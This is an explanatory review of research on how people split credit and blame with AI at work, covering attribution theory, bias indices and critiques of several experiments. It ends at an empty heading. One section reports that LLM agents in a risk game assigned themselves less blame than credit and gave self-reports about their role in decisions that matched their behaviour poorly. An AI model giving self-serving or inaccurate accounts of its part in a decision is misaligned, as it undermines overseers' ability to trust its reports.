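# How people divide credit and blame between themselves and AI at work

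## What credit, blame and the self-serving bias are

When people work with an AI system, both its output and their own decisions affect the result, so someone has to decide who deserves credit if the work goes well and who is to blame if it does not. Psychologists call a judgment about what or who caused an outcome an attribution. They have studied attributions since the 1950s, often by asking people to explain their own results, such as an exam grade or a lost match. Researchers who study work with AI take most of their concepts and measures from this older research. Its best-known finding is that people tend to take responsibility for their successes and attribute their failures to outside causes.

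The word "responsibility" covers several different judgments, and a small example shows how they differ. An AI system drafts a memo for an accounting firm's client and gives the wrong tax deadline. A reviewer at the firm skims the memo, misses the mistake and signs off. The client files late and pays a penalty.

Causal responsibility is how much an agent's action contributed to the outcome, whether or not the action was wrong. Here the AI system's error and the reviewer's signature both contributed, and the client would have filed on time if either had been absent. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) measures causal responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the agent's action decided the outcome. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every winning vote is decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter's responsibility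 is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before one supporter's vote was decisive, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6. In the memo case, k is 0 for both the reviewer and the AI system, so each has a responsibility of 1. Causal responsibility therefore need not add up to 100%, and a questionnaire that makes people split 100 points between themselves and a machine forces a trade-off that may not exist.

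Blame is a moral judgment that an agent did wrong in bringing about a bad outcome. In *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2012) tie it to what the judge believes about the agent's intentions and obligations. Their later model, summarized by Stafford (2015) in *Persuasive blame and third party blame*, adds whether the agent could have prevented the event. Blame for a reviewer who misses a wrong date in a memo therefore depends on whether the reviewer had a duty to check dates and enough time to do so. If the firm allows only four minutes per memo, the reviewer is less to blame, though their causal role is the same. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares three classic theories of attribution and makes the same distinction, noting that mitigating facts can lower blame while responsibility remains.

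Blame also depends on what the agent knows. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility the agent should expect, given that knowledge. A reviewer who put the chance of a wrong deadline at 5% would have a degree of blame of 0.05 for signing without reading. A reviewer who had seen the same system get half its deadlines wrong would have a degree of blame of 0.5, even though the act and the penalty were the same. Stafford notes that in the theory of Malle and colleagues, people direct blame only at agents, never at objects. Someone who "blames the software" may therefore be judging it morally, or may only mean that it caused the trouble.

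Credit is the recognition that an agent deserves for a good outcome. If the deadline had been right, the reviewer would have skimmed and signed in the same way, and few colleagues would have thought the reviewer deserved much praise. A person is accountable for an outcome if they must answer for it and can face sanctions for it. That person may have contributed very little, like the partner who runs the client's account and never saw the memo. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails.

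### Self-serving bias and egocentric bias

Self-serving bias means taking more responsibility for one's successes than for one's failures, beyond what the facts warrant. Egocentric bias means overestimating one's own share of joint work, whether it went well or badly. People can have both. Suppose that a user and an AI system contribute equally to everything they produce together. A user who claims 60% of the credit for the successes and 60% of the blame for the failures has an egocentric bias of ten percentage points and no self-serving bias. A user who claims 60% of the credit and accepts 40% of the blame has a self-serving bias but no egocentric bias on average, because the two shares average 50%.

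The classic study of egocentric bias is *Egocentric biases in availability and attribution* (Ross and Sicoly, 1979), which reports five experiments whose participants included student discussion groups and married couples. It examined memory as well as judgments of responsibility, because people may overestimate their share simply by recalling their own contributions more easily than anyone else's. When spouses estimate their shares of the housework, or team members their shares of a project, the estimates routinely add up to more than 100%, according to an essay on the science website Edge. This total is the usual evidence of the bias, since it shows that somebody is overclaiming even if nobody knows the true shares. Research on work with AI usually lacks this check because only the human fills in the questionnaire.

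There is much more evidence for the self-serving bias, and it is older. In a 1975 review, *Self-Serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, the psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross (the same Ross) found reasonable support for the claim that people take credit for success, but much weaker support for the claim that they deny responsibility for failure. They also doubted that either tendency had to come from vanity, and researchers still disagree about their reasons.

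Three decades later, Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) pooled 266 studies and found a bias in nearly all the samples. The average effect was d = 0.96, which is large by the standards of psychology. The statistic d is the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. If attributions follow bell curves of equal width, a gap of 0.96 means that about three times in four, a randomly chosen explanation of a good event will point more strongly to the person than a randomly chosen explanation of a bad event. But d measures how differently people explain good and bad events, and some of that difference may be accurate.

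El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022), in *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, removed that possibility by fixing the results in advance. Forty people chose between pairs of gambles while a scanner recorded their brain activity. They believed that some gambles were better than others. In fact every choice led to a win half the time. Participants played alone, with one partner, in a group of five, or in a condition where someone else chose for them, and they rated how responsible they felt for the outcome. They gave higher ratings after wins than after losses whenever they had a say in the choice:

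| Who chose | Rating after a win minus rating after a loss (in standard deviations of the difference) |
|---|---|
| The participant alone | 0.82 |
| The participant and one partner | 0.61 |
| A group of five | 0.77 |
| Someone else | 0.27 (not statistically significant) |

In El Zein and colleagues' study, participants felt less responsible overall in groups, but the gap between wins and losses stayed about the same size. The researchers had predicted a larger bias in groups, since a group offers other people to blame.

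On some trials, participants gave their rating before they saw the result, as a baseline. When people decided alone, they raised their rating after a win and lowered it after a loss. In pairs and groups, when the joint choice matched their own, they raised it even more after a win and did not lower it after a loss. So sharing a decision helped people claim credit but did not measurably help them escape blame. However, the stakes were small, because a loss only meant missing part of a £5 bonus, and nobody had a job or reputation to protect.

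### Two explanations

One explanation is that people protect their self-esteem, because it feels better to own a success than a failure. If so, the bias should grow when more is at stake for a person's self-image. Campbell and Sedikides (1999), in *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias*, sorted the features of earlier studies by how much they threatened participants' self-image, and found a larger bias where the threat was greater. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, describe an experiment in which people were more self-serving in explaining their test results when they heard that the test was well established than when they heard that it was new and unproven.

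Shepperd and colleagues separate this motive from the wish to look good to others, which can reduce the bias. In one experiment they review, people claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought their claims would stay private than when they thought the group would see them.

The other explanation does not require a motive. People usually expect to succeed because they think they are competent, so a success needs no further explanation. When they fail, the result conflicts with that belief, and they look for other causes before questioning their own competence. Someone who starts with too high an opinion of themselves can therefore reach a self-serving conclusion by ordinary reasoning.

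A worked example shows how far this goes. A user and an AI system each write half of a report, and the report fails if either half contains an error. Errors in the two halves are independent. The user believes that their own half is right 90% of the time and the AI's half 60% of the time, so they expect the report to succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and to fail with probability 0.46. The report fails, and the user does not know why. By Bayes' rule:

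- the probability that the AI erred is 0.4 / 0.46 = 0.87;
- the probability that the user erred is 0.1 / 0.46 = 0.22.

(The two figures add up to more than 1 because both halves may be wrong.) Suppose that both parties are actually right 80% of the time. The report then fails with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, and each figure should be 0.2 / 0.36 = 0.56. The user has done the arithmetic correctly and is not trying to avoid blame, but still overstates the chance that the AI erred by about 30 percentage points and understates the chance that they erred themselves by more than that.

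The same beliefs lead the user to take too much credit when the user and the AI each look for the answer to a question and only one of them needs to find it. After a success, the user puts the probability that they found the answer at 0.9 / 0.96 = 0.94, and the probability that the AI found it at 0.6 / 0.96 = 0.63. With true reliabilities of 0.8, both figures should be 0.83. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2021), in *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases*, reach this conclusion in a more general economic model, in which overconfident people take too much credit for success and put too much of the blame for failure on their circumstances.

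Experience may not correct the user's mistake. In the two-halves task, the user sees only whether each report succeeds, and the success rate depends only on the product of the two reliabilities. If both are really 0.8, the success rate is 64%. A user who believes their own reliability is 0.9 and the AI's is 0.71 also expects about 64%, so even a thousand reports would give them no reason to change their mind. To correct the mistake, somebody has to check which half was wrong in the failed reports.

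Attributions can also feed back into beliefs. In a model from *Interactions between attributions and beliefs at trial-by-trial level*, players who think they are skilled are more likely to credit wins to themselves and blame losses on something else. After each round, they revise their estimate of their own skill by an amount that depends on what they thought caused the result. If a loss they blame on bad luck lowers that estimate only a little, they can keep a high opinion of themselves through many losses.

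There is good experimental evidence that inflated beliefs matter. In *Blaming luck, claiming skill* (Okamoto, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), people played a touchscreen game in which they hit cartoon moles. The reward depended on how close to the centre they hit in some stretches of the game and was random in others. Players weren't told which stretches were which, and after each hit they had to say whether skill or chance had decided the result. The 51 players in the main analysis said "skill" significantly more often after a reward than after a miss.

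Okamoto and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model to the answers. One parameter was how large the players thought the rewarded zone was. On average they behaved as if it were almost twice its true size, so they thought they were hitting well when they were not. Two other parameters captured how much more weight players gave to good news than to bad. The researchers compared versions of the model by AIC, a score that improves with fit and worsens with complexity, where lower is better. Forcing the model to use the true size of the zone made the score worse by about 62 points, while forcing it to treat good and bad news alike made it worse by 19 or 38 points, depending on which of the two parameters they fixed. Both mechanisms contributed, but the players' inflated view of their own ability mattered more.

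The self-esteem explanation is still useful. In *What to Blame?*, Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) gave people feedback that depended on both their own ability and a second factor. Participants updated their beliefs in a biased way when the second factor was a teammate's ability, but without bias when it was random. Overconfidence about oneself should distort updating in both cases, so it cannot fully explain the difference.

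It is unclear how this result applies to work with AI, because users may treat an AI system more like a teammate or more like a random process. King's College London's *How we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* describes the non-human partner in this research as "a virtual robot", which is very different from a system that writes fluent prose and replies to users. It also reports that participants with a human partner overrated the partner's abilities as well as their own, so the bias in that experiment was not simply a matter of shifting blame onto someone else.

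Researchers have long argued over whether the self-serving bias comes from motives or from reasoning. Shepperd and colleagues think this is a false choice, since a motive can shape which evidence people look for and how closely they examine it. That seems right as psychology, but the distinction still matters for reducing the bias. Accurate records of who made which error should help a user who has sincerely misjudged their own reliability, but may do little for one who is afraid of looking incompetent.

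### Measuring the bias

A common way to measure the bias is to ask people, after a success and after a failure, how far they themselves caused the result (the internal attribution) and how far something else did (the external attribution). The index is then:

bias = ½ × [(internal − external after success) + (external − internal after failure)]

For example, a user might rate themselves and the AI as causes of an outcome on a scale from 1 to 7. After a success, they give themselves 6 and the AI 4. After a failure, they give themselves 3 and the AI 5. The index is ½ × [(6 − 4) + (5 − 3)] = 2. On this scale it ranges from −6 to 6, and a negative value means the person, on balance, judges themselves more harshly than the AI. Researchers used this index in a 2026 experiment with students.

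The index correctly excludes pure egocentric bias. A user who gives themselves 6 and the AI 4 every time scores ½ × [2 − 2] = 0. But it can also give the same score to users who claim extra credit and users who shed blame. One user might rate themselves 6 and the AI 4 after a success, then give both 4 after a failure. Another might give both 4 after a success, then rate themselves 3 and the AI 5 after a failure. Both users score 1, although the first is only claiming extra credit and the second is only shedding blame. An organization that wants to hear about mistakes has much more reason to worry about the second. Telling the two apart requires the separate ratings or a baseline like the one El Zein and colleagues collected.

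A positive index does not by itself prove bias. If the user in the two-halves example really is right 90% of the time and the AI 60% of the time, then 0.87 and 0.22 are the correct answers, and the user who blames the AI is well informed. Research on sport has the same problem. Mullen and Riordan's *Self‐Serving Attributions For Performance In Naturalistic Settings* combined 91 statistical tests of how people explain sporting results and found reliable effects for every kind of explanation it examined, including ability and luck. But athletes who win have often played better than athletes who lose, so when winners credit their ability and losers do not, both may be right. In offices too, the reports that fail are probably not a random sample of all reports, and the AI may really have done worse on them.

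Researchers can separate bias from real differences in contribution in two ways. They can assign outcomes at random, for instance by telling half the participants that the joint work succeeded and the other half that it failed, regardless of what they did. Both halves contributed equally on average, so differences in what they contributed cannot explain why their attributions differ. Researchers can also establish the true contributions and compare each judgment with them, as Okamoto and colleagues did by controlling when skill affected the outcome.

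*People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* points out that someone who knows an outcome was random should attribute it to chance, whether it was good or bad. Participants who do not know this may sincerely believe that they are better than the AI, accept the false report of failure and conclude that the AI probably erred. Their judgment goes beyond what the facts warrant, so it counts as self-serving bias under the definition above. But random assignment alone cannot show whether they reasoned badly or wanted to protect themselves. Researchers also need to know what the participants believed beforehand.

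An index of zero proves little by itself either. If the AI made the error in nine failures out of ten and the user splits the blame evenly, the user takes more blame than they deserve. Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty with a scenario experiment, in which participants judge a described event, because the description can state exactly who did what. But the participants then have no real success or failure of their own to explain.

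## Experiments in which people work with a machine and then divide credit and blame

Researchers have people do a task with a machine, tell them how it went, and then ask who was responsible, so that people are judging a success or failure of their own. These experiments are few and mostly small, and the machines range from a 1990s desktop computer to ChatGPT. Several researchers found that users favoured themselves. But users who blame a machine are sometimes right, and most of these experiments do little to distinguish biased judgments from accurate ones.

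### Early experiments with computers and robots

Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats*, studied when users blame a computer for a failure and credit it for a success. They varied whether the outcome was good or bad, whether the computer's "personality" was similar to the user's, and how much control the user had. (Nass's group usually gave a computer a personality through the wording of its messages, which could be assertive or hesitant.) This made eight combinations, with ten of the 80 participants in each.

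When the outcome was bad, people who worked with a computer whose personality was similar to their own were less likely to blame it, and more likely to blame themselves, than people whose computer had a dissimilar personality. When the outcome was good, they were more likely to credit the computer and less likely to credit themselves. Similarity therefore reduced the self-serving bias after both successes and failures. A computer's personality should make no difference to how much it contributed, so at least one of the two groups must have misjudged the split. Finding out which would require a measure of the true contributions.

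Users with more control attributed the outcome more to themselves, whether it was good or bad. This seems reasonable, because someone with more control usually does contribute more. It doesn't change the self-serving bias, because equal increases after success and failure cancel out in the bias index. By the same logic, an employee who only approves what an AI system has written should feel less responsible for both successes and failures than one who directed the system step by step.

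The main weakness is the small sample. Moon and Nass had about 20 people in each group when they compared similar and dissimilar computers after a bad outcome. With groups of that size, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. Small experiments that do detect a difference also tend to overestimate its size.

Most later studies had similar results. Moon (2003) linked the bias to whether users had told the computer things about themselves. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) describes two more studies. You and colleagues (2011) found the bias in people who had a robot as an instructor. Vilaza and colleagues (2014) built a computer game in which a player and a machine agent jointly steered a ball past obstacles to collect a target. Players blamed the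 agent when they lost and took the credit when they won. Because both steered the same ball, a player couldn't easily tell whose input had caused a crash. This left room for a self-serving guess, but it also made it hard for anyone to show that the guess was wrong.

Hsiung and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with a different result. Fifty-five people each worked with a human partner to balance a weighted box and carry it along a fixed path, and then learned that they had performed poorly. The researchers used human pairs as a stand-in for future teams of people and robots. They predicted that participants would blame their partners, but those whose walk had gone as expected tended to blame themselves. Those who had met a surprising event divided the blame evenly among themselves, their partner and the event, and they trusted their partner more than the other group did. Nobody in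 the experiment succeeded, so it cannot measure a self-serving bias, but it does show that people don't always blame their partner for a poor performance.

People can also credit or blame someone other than themselves or the machine. Hsiung and colleagues mention a hospital where nurses blamed co-workers for having disturbed a delivery robot that behaved inexplicably. A questionnaire that offers only "me" and "the machine" would miss this.

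### A treasure hunt with a rigged ranking

Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, asked 31 students to find three hidden treasures as fast as possible using a smartphone app that located the treasures and suggested routes. They encouraged the students to think of the app as an intelligent teammate. They then told some students, chosen at random, that they ranked 1st of 74 players and told the others that they ranked 68th, regardless of how they had played.

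The researchers expected winners to take responsibility and losers to blame the app. Winners and losers did not differ significantly in how much they attributed the result to themselves, though the difference came close (p = 0.06), or in how much they attributed it to the app (p = 0.15).

This is only weak evidence that the bias was absent. The rigged ranking accounted for about 15% of the variation in self-attribution that the other variables left unexplained. Most psychologists would call that a large effect, but the sample was too small to establish it. If the true effect were as big as the average that Mezulis and colleagues found, a simple comparison of 31 people would still miss it about a quarter of the time.

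A bigger problem is that Jia and colleagues measured attribution with statements that aren't about who was responsible for the result. For attribution to the app, students rated how far they agreed that "the app deliberately acted in the given way". For attribution to oneself, the statement was "I felt that I had control over the game process". A student who thought a bug in the app had made them lose the game would disagree that it acted deliberately, and would be counted as not blaming it. And a student who has just heard that they came first of 74 may well feel, looking back, that they had things under control, without having any view about the app.

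Jia and colleagues found the difference they had predicted between more and less sociable students. Less sociable students attributed the outcome more to themselves when they won than when they lost, and they also saw less intention in the app when they lost. So after a loss they rated both themselves and the app low, whereas a student looking for a scapegoat would have rated the app high. More sociable students gave both fairly high ratings whatever the result. The sample was so small that a few unusual students could have produced this pattern, so the experiment would need to be repeated before anyone relied on it.

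The researchers suggest that losing may not have mattered enough for students to defend themselves, since a bad ranking in a treasure hunt has no consequences. The stakes are similarly low in most of the experiments with machines. If people blame machines mainly to protect a job or a reputation, laboratory studies will tend to underestimate how often they do it.

### A teammate or a random number

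Coutts and colleagues tracked how people changed their beliefs about ability after feedback. The bias they found with a teammate disappeared when a random factor replaced the teammate. Some press coverage presented this as good news about working with AI, but whether it is depends on the details of the experiment.

According to King's College London, 426 students did a computerized quiz and each got a partner. They received feedback on the team's performance and estimated how good they and their partner were. Later they could swap their partner for a randomly picked one, and they made their estimates again.

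An invented example shows what unbiased updating requires. Suppose a student thinks there is a 60% chance that they did well on the quiz and a 50% chance that their teammate did. Bad feedback arrives 10% of the time if both did well, 50% of the time if only one did, and 90% of the time if neither did. The overall chance of bad feedback is then:

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.46

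The four terms cover the cases where both do well, only the student does, only the teammate does, and neither does. After bad feedback, the student should lower their estimate of the chance that they did well from 60% to (0.03 + 0.15) / 0.46 = 39%, and of the chance that the teammate did well from 50% to (0.03 + 0.10) / 0.46 = 28%. A student who shifts the blame to the teammate would lower their own figure too little and the teammate's too much.

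Students with human teammates, by contrast, gave bad news too little weight in judging both themselves and their teammates. In the example, they might have ended at 50% for themselves and 42% for the teammate. This made them too content with their partner, and they hesitated to swap even when a replacement might have been better. *No one to blame* (Coutts, Gerhards and Murad, 2018), an early summary of the work, reports that participants took too much credit for good feedback but did not blame bad feedback on either member of the team.

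Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2018) also had a control group, described in a talk summary (*CREED Seminars Amsterdam*), who judged a team they did not belong to. These outsiders weighed good and bad feedback evenly and did not favour either member. If participants had just found the arithmetic too hard, the outsiders should have made the same mistakes. The bias seems to need a personal stake, or at least an inflated initial opinion of oneself.

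The published accounts describe the non-human partner differently. The journal article's abstract calls it a "random fundamental", an economist's term for an underlying quantity that affects the result and, in this case, comes from chance. King's College London and *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024) both call it "a virtual robot", and both quote Zahra Murad, one of the researchers, as concluding that overconfidence is less of a problem for employees who work with "a robot or an AI tool".

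Both descriptions could be accurate, because an experimenter can easily present a random number as a robot. *When success doesn't stick*, for example, describes a task in which people estimate things like an animal's weight, while a "computer agent" occasionally manipulates the feedback on how well they did. The article refers to "angel and devil robots". Neither the abstract nor the press accounts of the work by Coutts and colleagues include the instructions to participants. The wording matters because a robot described as having a certain level of skill is a little more like an AI system than a computer described as drawing a number, which participants would understand as luck.

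But even the more generous reading does not support Murad's conclusion about AI tools, because the experiment used a random number, which gives no advice. Someone who works with an AI system can usually read its output and reject it, so when the system makes a mistake, the user has often made one too by accepting it. That gives the user a reason to be defensive that participants in the experiment did not have. Coutts and colleagues also report a validation experiment in which people distorted their beliefs more when the outcomes came from human actions, so the result for a random number may not apply to a chatbot that users treat like a person.

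Randomness does not reliably remove the bias either. In Okamoto and colleagues' mole-hitting game, players blamed pure chance for their misses and were overconfident when they did so. One difference is that Okamoto and colleagues asked players to explain each hit, while Coutts and colleagues asked people to estimate abilities. People may find it easier to excuse a single miss than to maintain a false belief about their ability when asked for a number.

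### Students answering questions with ChatGPT

Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, used an actual chatbot and a much larger sample: 342 undergraduates at a university in Huainan, China. Each student worked through 24 multiple-choice questions, which involved short logic and probability problems, reading tables and graphs, and judging whether claims were credible. They first answered each question on their own. Ren had assigned them at random to three groups of 114:

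- One group went straight on to a final answer.
- Another group consulted ChatGPT, running the model GPT-5.4, and could ask up to two follow-up questions before giving a final answer.
- The last group did the same, but after the chat they also had to ask themselves three things: what their own reason for the answer was, which part of ChatGPT's explanation rested on evidence and not just fluency, and what would make them reject its recommendation.

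Students then learned whether they were right and rated four causes of the result from 1 to 7. The bias index counts two of these causes as internal (their ability and their effort) and two as external (the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task).

| | No AI | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| ChatGPT's recommendation correct | – | 66.3% | 67.0% |
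| Wrong recommendations that students accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Rise in confidence (on a scale of 0 to 100) | 1.5 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Bias index (possible range −6 to 6) | – | 0.42 | 0.21 |

The reflection questions halved the bias index. The difference of 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.34) is unlikely to be due to chance, though it is small given the range of the index. Ren concludes that students with unrestricted access to ChatGPT were more self-serving, and that reflection reduced this bias.

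A problem with that conclusion is that the table has no bias index for students who worked without AI, because they had no AI advice to rate. The experiment therefore can't show whether ChatGPT made anybody more self-serving. An index of 0.42 might be no higher than the same students would show after an ordinary exam. Ren recognizes this and bases the main comparison only on the two groups that used ChatGPT.

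The other problem is that students who took wrong advice from ChatGPT had good reason to blame it. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how good. In the group without reflection, ChatGPT was wrong 33.7% of the time and students accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations. So 0.337 × 0.624, or 21.0%, of all their final answers were mistakes that ChatGPT had recommended. The same calculation for both groups gives:

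| Share of all final answers | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and recommended by ChatGPT | 21.0% | 13.1% |
| Wrong, and not recommended by ChatGPT | 6.6% | 11.8% |
| All wrong answers | 27.6% | 24.9% |

ChatGPT had recommended about 76% of the wrong answers in the group without reflection, but only 53% in the group with it. Students who reflected repeated fewer of ChatGPT's mistakes but made more of their own. Even students who assigned blame fairly would therefore have blamed the AI less in the reflection group. After a wrong answer, the students in that group did rate the AI's advice as a cause 0.46 points lower than the other group did. That lower rating reduces the bias index by about 0.12, which is more than half of the difference between the groups. Across both groups, students who accepted more wrong advice also tended to have a higher bias index (a correlation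 of 0.34), as they would if they assigned blame accurately.

Some of the students' judgments may still have been unfair. Some students who agreed with ChatGPT's wrong answer had probably picked it before they opened the chat, so ChatGPT didn't mislead them. And a student who accepts bad advice without checking it could reasonably rate their own lack of effort as a cause too. Ren recorded every student's initial answer and every recommendation, so the data could settle much of this. Blaming ChatGPT is at least partly fair if a student dropped the right answer on its advice, and plainly self-serving if the student rejected its right answer, but the index pools these cases.

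Students answered the reflection questions before deciding on a final answer, so the questions changed what students did as well as how they explained it afterwards. To test whether reflection makes attributions fairer, a researcher could ask the questions after the final answer but before the ratings, when students can no longer change their decisions. Students in the reflection group also spent about 18 seconds longer on each question, and a delay alone might have had some of the same effect.

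The agreement rates Ren reports are also too low to fit the other results. Students without the reflection questions reportedly ended up agreeing with ChatGPT on 59% of the tasks. These students got 72.4% of the answers right. When ChatGPT was wrong, they can have been right at most 37.6% of the time, or on 12.7% of all tasks. The student and ChatGPT must therefore both have been right, and so agreed, on at least 59.7% of tasks. Students also accepted a wrong recommendation on 21.0% of tasks, which brings agreement to at least 80%. For the reflection group, the minimum is about 68%, against a reported 47%.

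One possible explanation is that a measure was mislabelled. Students switched from their own answer to ChatGPT's on 58.6% of trials in one group and 46.8% in the other, almost exactly the reported agreement rates. If this is a mistake, it need not affect the attribution index, which does not use the agreement rate, but it does affect the finding that reflection made students more aware of how much they relied on ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also right on exactly two thirds of trials (3,648 of 5,472), which is an oddly round result for a model that students were querying live.

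The fall in accepted errors is still the experiment's most useful result, and it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the attribution ratings. But the accuracy of the final work rose by less than three percentage points, because the students who resisted ChatGPT's mistakes made others. The stakes were also low, since students received the same course credit however well they did.

### When AI agents divide the blame

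Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had AI agents play a game that 764 people had played in an earlier experiment. Two players each choose one of nine positions. Positions further forward offer a larger reward but a higher risk that a predator attacks and both players lose points. The pair ends up at the midpoint of the two choices and shares the result equally. After every round, each player rates how much of the credit or blame is theirs, on a five-step scale from 0 (all the partner's) to 1 (all their own).

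On average, people claimed a share of the credit that was 0.081 larger than the share of the blame they accepted. The gap was 0.031 for the 800 agents. Okada and colleagues call this gap an egocentric bias, but psychologists usually call it a self-serving bias.

The agents may look much fairer than the people partly because they hardly used the scale. They chose the midpoint on 74% of trials and never took all of the credit or blame. Relative to how much the gap varied between players, the bias was nearly the same size in both groups, at 0.48 standard deviations for people and 0.43 for agents.

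The researchers also split the ratings by who had taken the bigger risk:

| The player's position | People: credit | People: blame | Agents: credit | Agents: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than the partner's | 0.469 | 0.300 | 0.434 | 0.430 |
| Same as the partner's | 0.524 | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Riskier than the partner's | 0.656 | 0.619 | 0.656 | 0.568 |

The middle row is the best test of bias, because two players who choose the same position have contributed equally. People showed only a slight bias in that row, and the agents showed none.

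Most of the gap between people's credit and blame came from the safer players, who took nearly half the credit and less than a third of the blame. Some of that gap is reasonable, because caution makes an attack less likely. But caution also kept the reward down. The agents' bias is harder to defend because it appeared mainly in the riskier agents, which assigned themselves less blame for attacks than credit for rewards, even though their choices had made the attacks more likely.

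All the agents ran on one model, Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight system from 2024, with prompts that made them cautious, neutral or bold. They played only against each other, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would divide blame with a human colleague. People who gave more weight to their partner's wishes when choosing a position also tended to be less biased in dividing credit and blame. This link was weaker among agents, and it disappeared once the researchers accounted for how far apart the two players' choices were. Because the agents' judgments had little to do with their behaviour, Okada and colleagues warn people who oversee agents against relying on what the agents report about their own part in a decision.

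## Experiments with described accidents and mistakes

In a scenario experiment, participants read a short description of an accident or mistake, usually online, and rate how responsible each party is. Researchers randomly assign each participant a version of the description. The versions differ in only one detail, such as whether a worker's partner is a colleague or an AI system, so any reliable difference in the ratings comes from that detail.

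Described scenarios let researchers study events they could not stage, such as a fatal crash, and recruit several hundred participants cheaply. In some scenarios, participants judge a stranger. In others, they imagine being the worker and judge their own responsibility for a hypothetical mistake in a job they do not have.

### Sharing the blame for a bad loan

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments with 1,801 people. In Study 1, participants imagined working in a bank's loan department with either an AI system or a colleague as their teammate. The team checked documents such as payslips and decided how much each client could borrow. Participants then read that clients had complained of discrimination and that an internal audit had found the team responsible. The description did not show which member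 of the team had made the mistake.

Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between themselves and the teammate. On the final scale, 0 means the teammate is fully responsible and 100 means the participant is. The later studies changed the mistake, and some asked about another employee.

| Study | Participants | Mistake | Person judged | Share with a human teammate | Share with an AI teammate |
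|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 40.81 | 47.81 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified client finances | An employee | 51.42 | 64.59 |
| 2 | (same study) | Wrong file numbers | An employee | 53.83 | 64.96 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans too large to repay | Oneself | 48.49 | 58.85 |
| 4 | 601 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 45.30 | 55.64 |
| 4 | (same study) | Discriminatory lending | "Jo" | 55.08 | 64.10 |

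The human's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate in every comparison, and the seriousness of the mistake made no difference. The effect was weakest in Study 1, at 0.24 standard deviations (p = 0.036), and it falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058) in an analysis that accounts for which end of the slider stood for the participant. In the other studies, the effects were between 0.40 and 0.71 standard deviations and very unlikely to be due to chance.

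Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy, meaning how free each teammate seems to make decisions independently. People excuse someone who could not have acted otherwise, and an AI system seems bound by its instructions and assigned role. The human then seems to be the one who could have questioned or overruled the decision. In Study 2, participants also used sliders to indicate which teammate had more freedom and more say. Having an AI teammate raised the human's autonomy score by 17.6 points, and each of those points was associated with about 0.30 points more responsibility. Multiplying the two gives 5.3 points, or 44% of the total effect of 12.15 points.

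So more than half of the effect has some other cause. The 44% is also uncertain, because participants rated autonomy after they had divided the responsibility, and some may have rated the AI as less autonomous in order to justify their answer. The researchers tested two other explanations and found no support for either. Having an AI teammate did not significantly increase the threat people felt to their self-worth, and how much of a mind they saw in the teammate did not predict how they divided the responsibility.

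The choice of questions may explain some of the effect. In Studies 2 to 4, the score is an average of three sliders: whom the outcome depended on, who was most responsible, and who should take most of the punishment. Punishing an AI system makes little sense. A participant who split the first two evenly and put 80 points of the punishment on the human would average 60, which is about what the researchers found. Study 1 asked only about responsibility and had the smallest effect. But answers to the three questions tended to go together, so the punishment question is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

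### Does this override the self-serving bias?

The experiments do not support Nyilasy and colleagues' conclusion that the effect is strong enough to counteract the self-serving bias, mainly because every scenario ended in failure. They base this conclusion on people taking responsibility for a mistake when they could have blamed an AI. But someone who takes 55 points of the responsibility for a bad loan and 75 points for a profitable one has a strong self-serving bias, and an experiment without profitable loans would measure only the 55.

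People also went easier on themselves than on others, whether their teammate was an AI or a human. In Study 4, participants with an AI teammate gave themselves 8.5 points less responsibility than other participants gave Jo for the same mistake. With a human teammate, the gap was 9.8 points, which is not significantly different (p = 0.716). Participants rated themselves, and others rated Jo, as more responsible when the teammate was an AI.

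Even with an AI teammate, participants in Study 1 gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility on average. With about 150 people in that group, the average of 47.81 is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But people disagreed widely about how to share responsibility with an AI. The standard deviation was 33 points, compared with 24 for a human teammate.

Participants also had nothing at stake, because the loan was imaginary. The slider left out the bank that designed the process and the company that built the AI, so participants could not use it to blame either of them. Finally, Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publish their analysis plan before collecting the data. This matters most for Study 1, where the result depends on a small choice in the analysis.

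### Other imagined successes and failures

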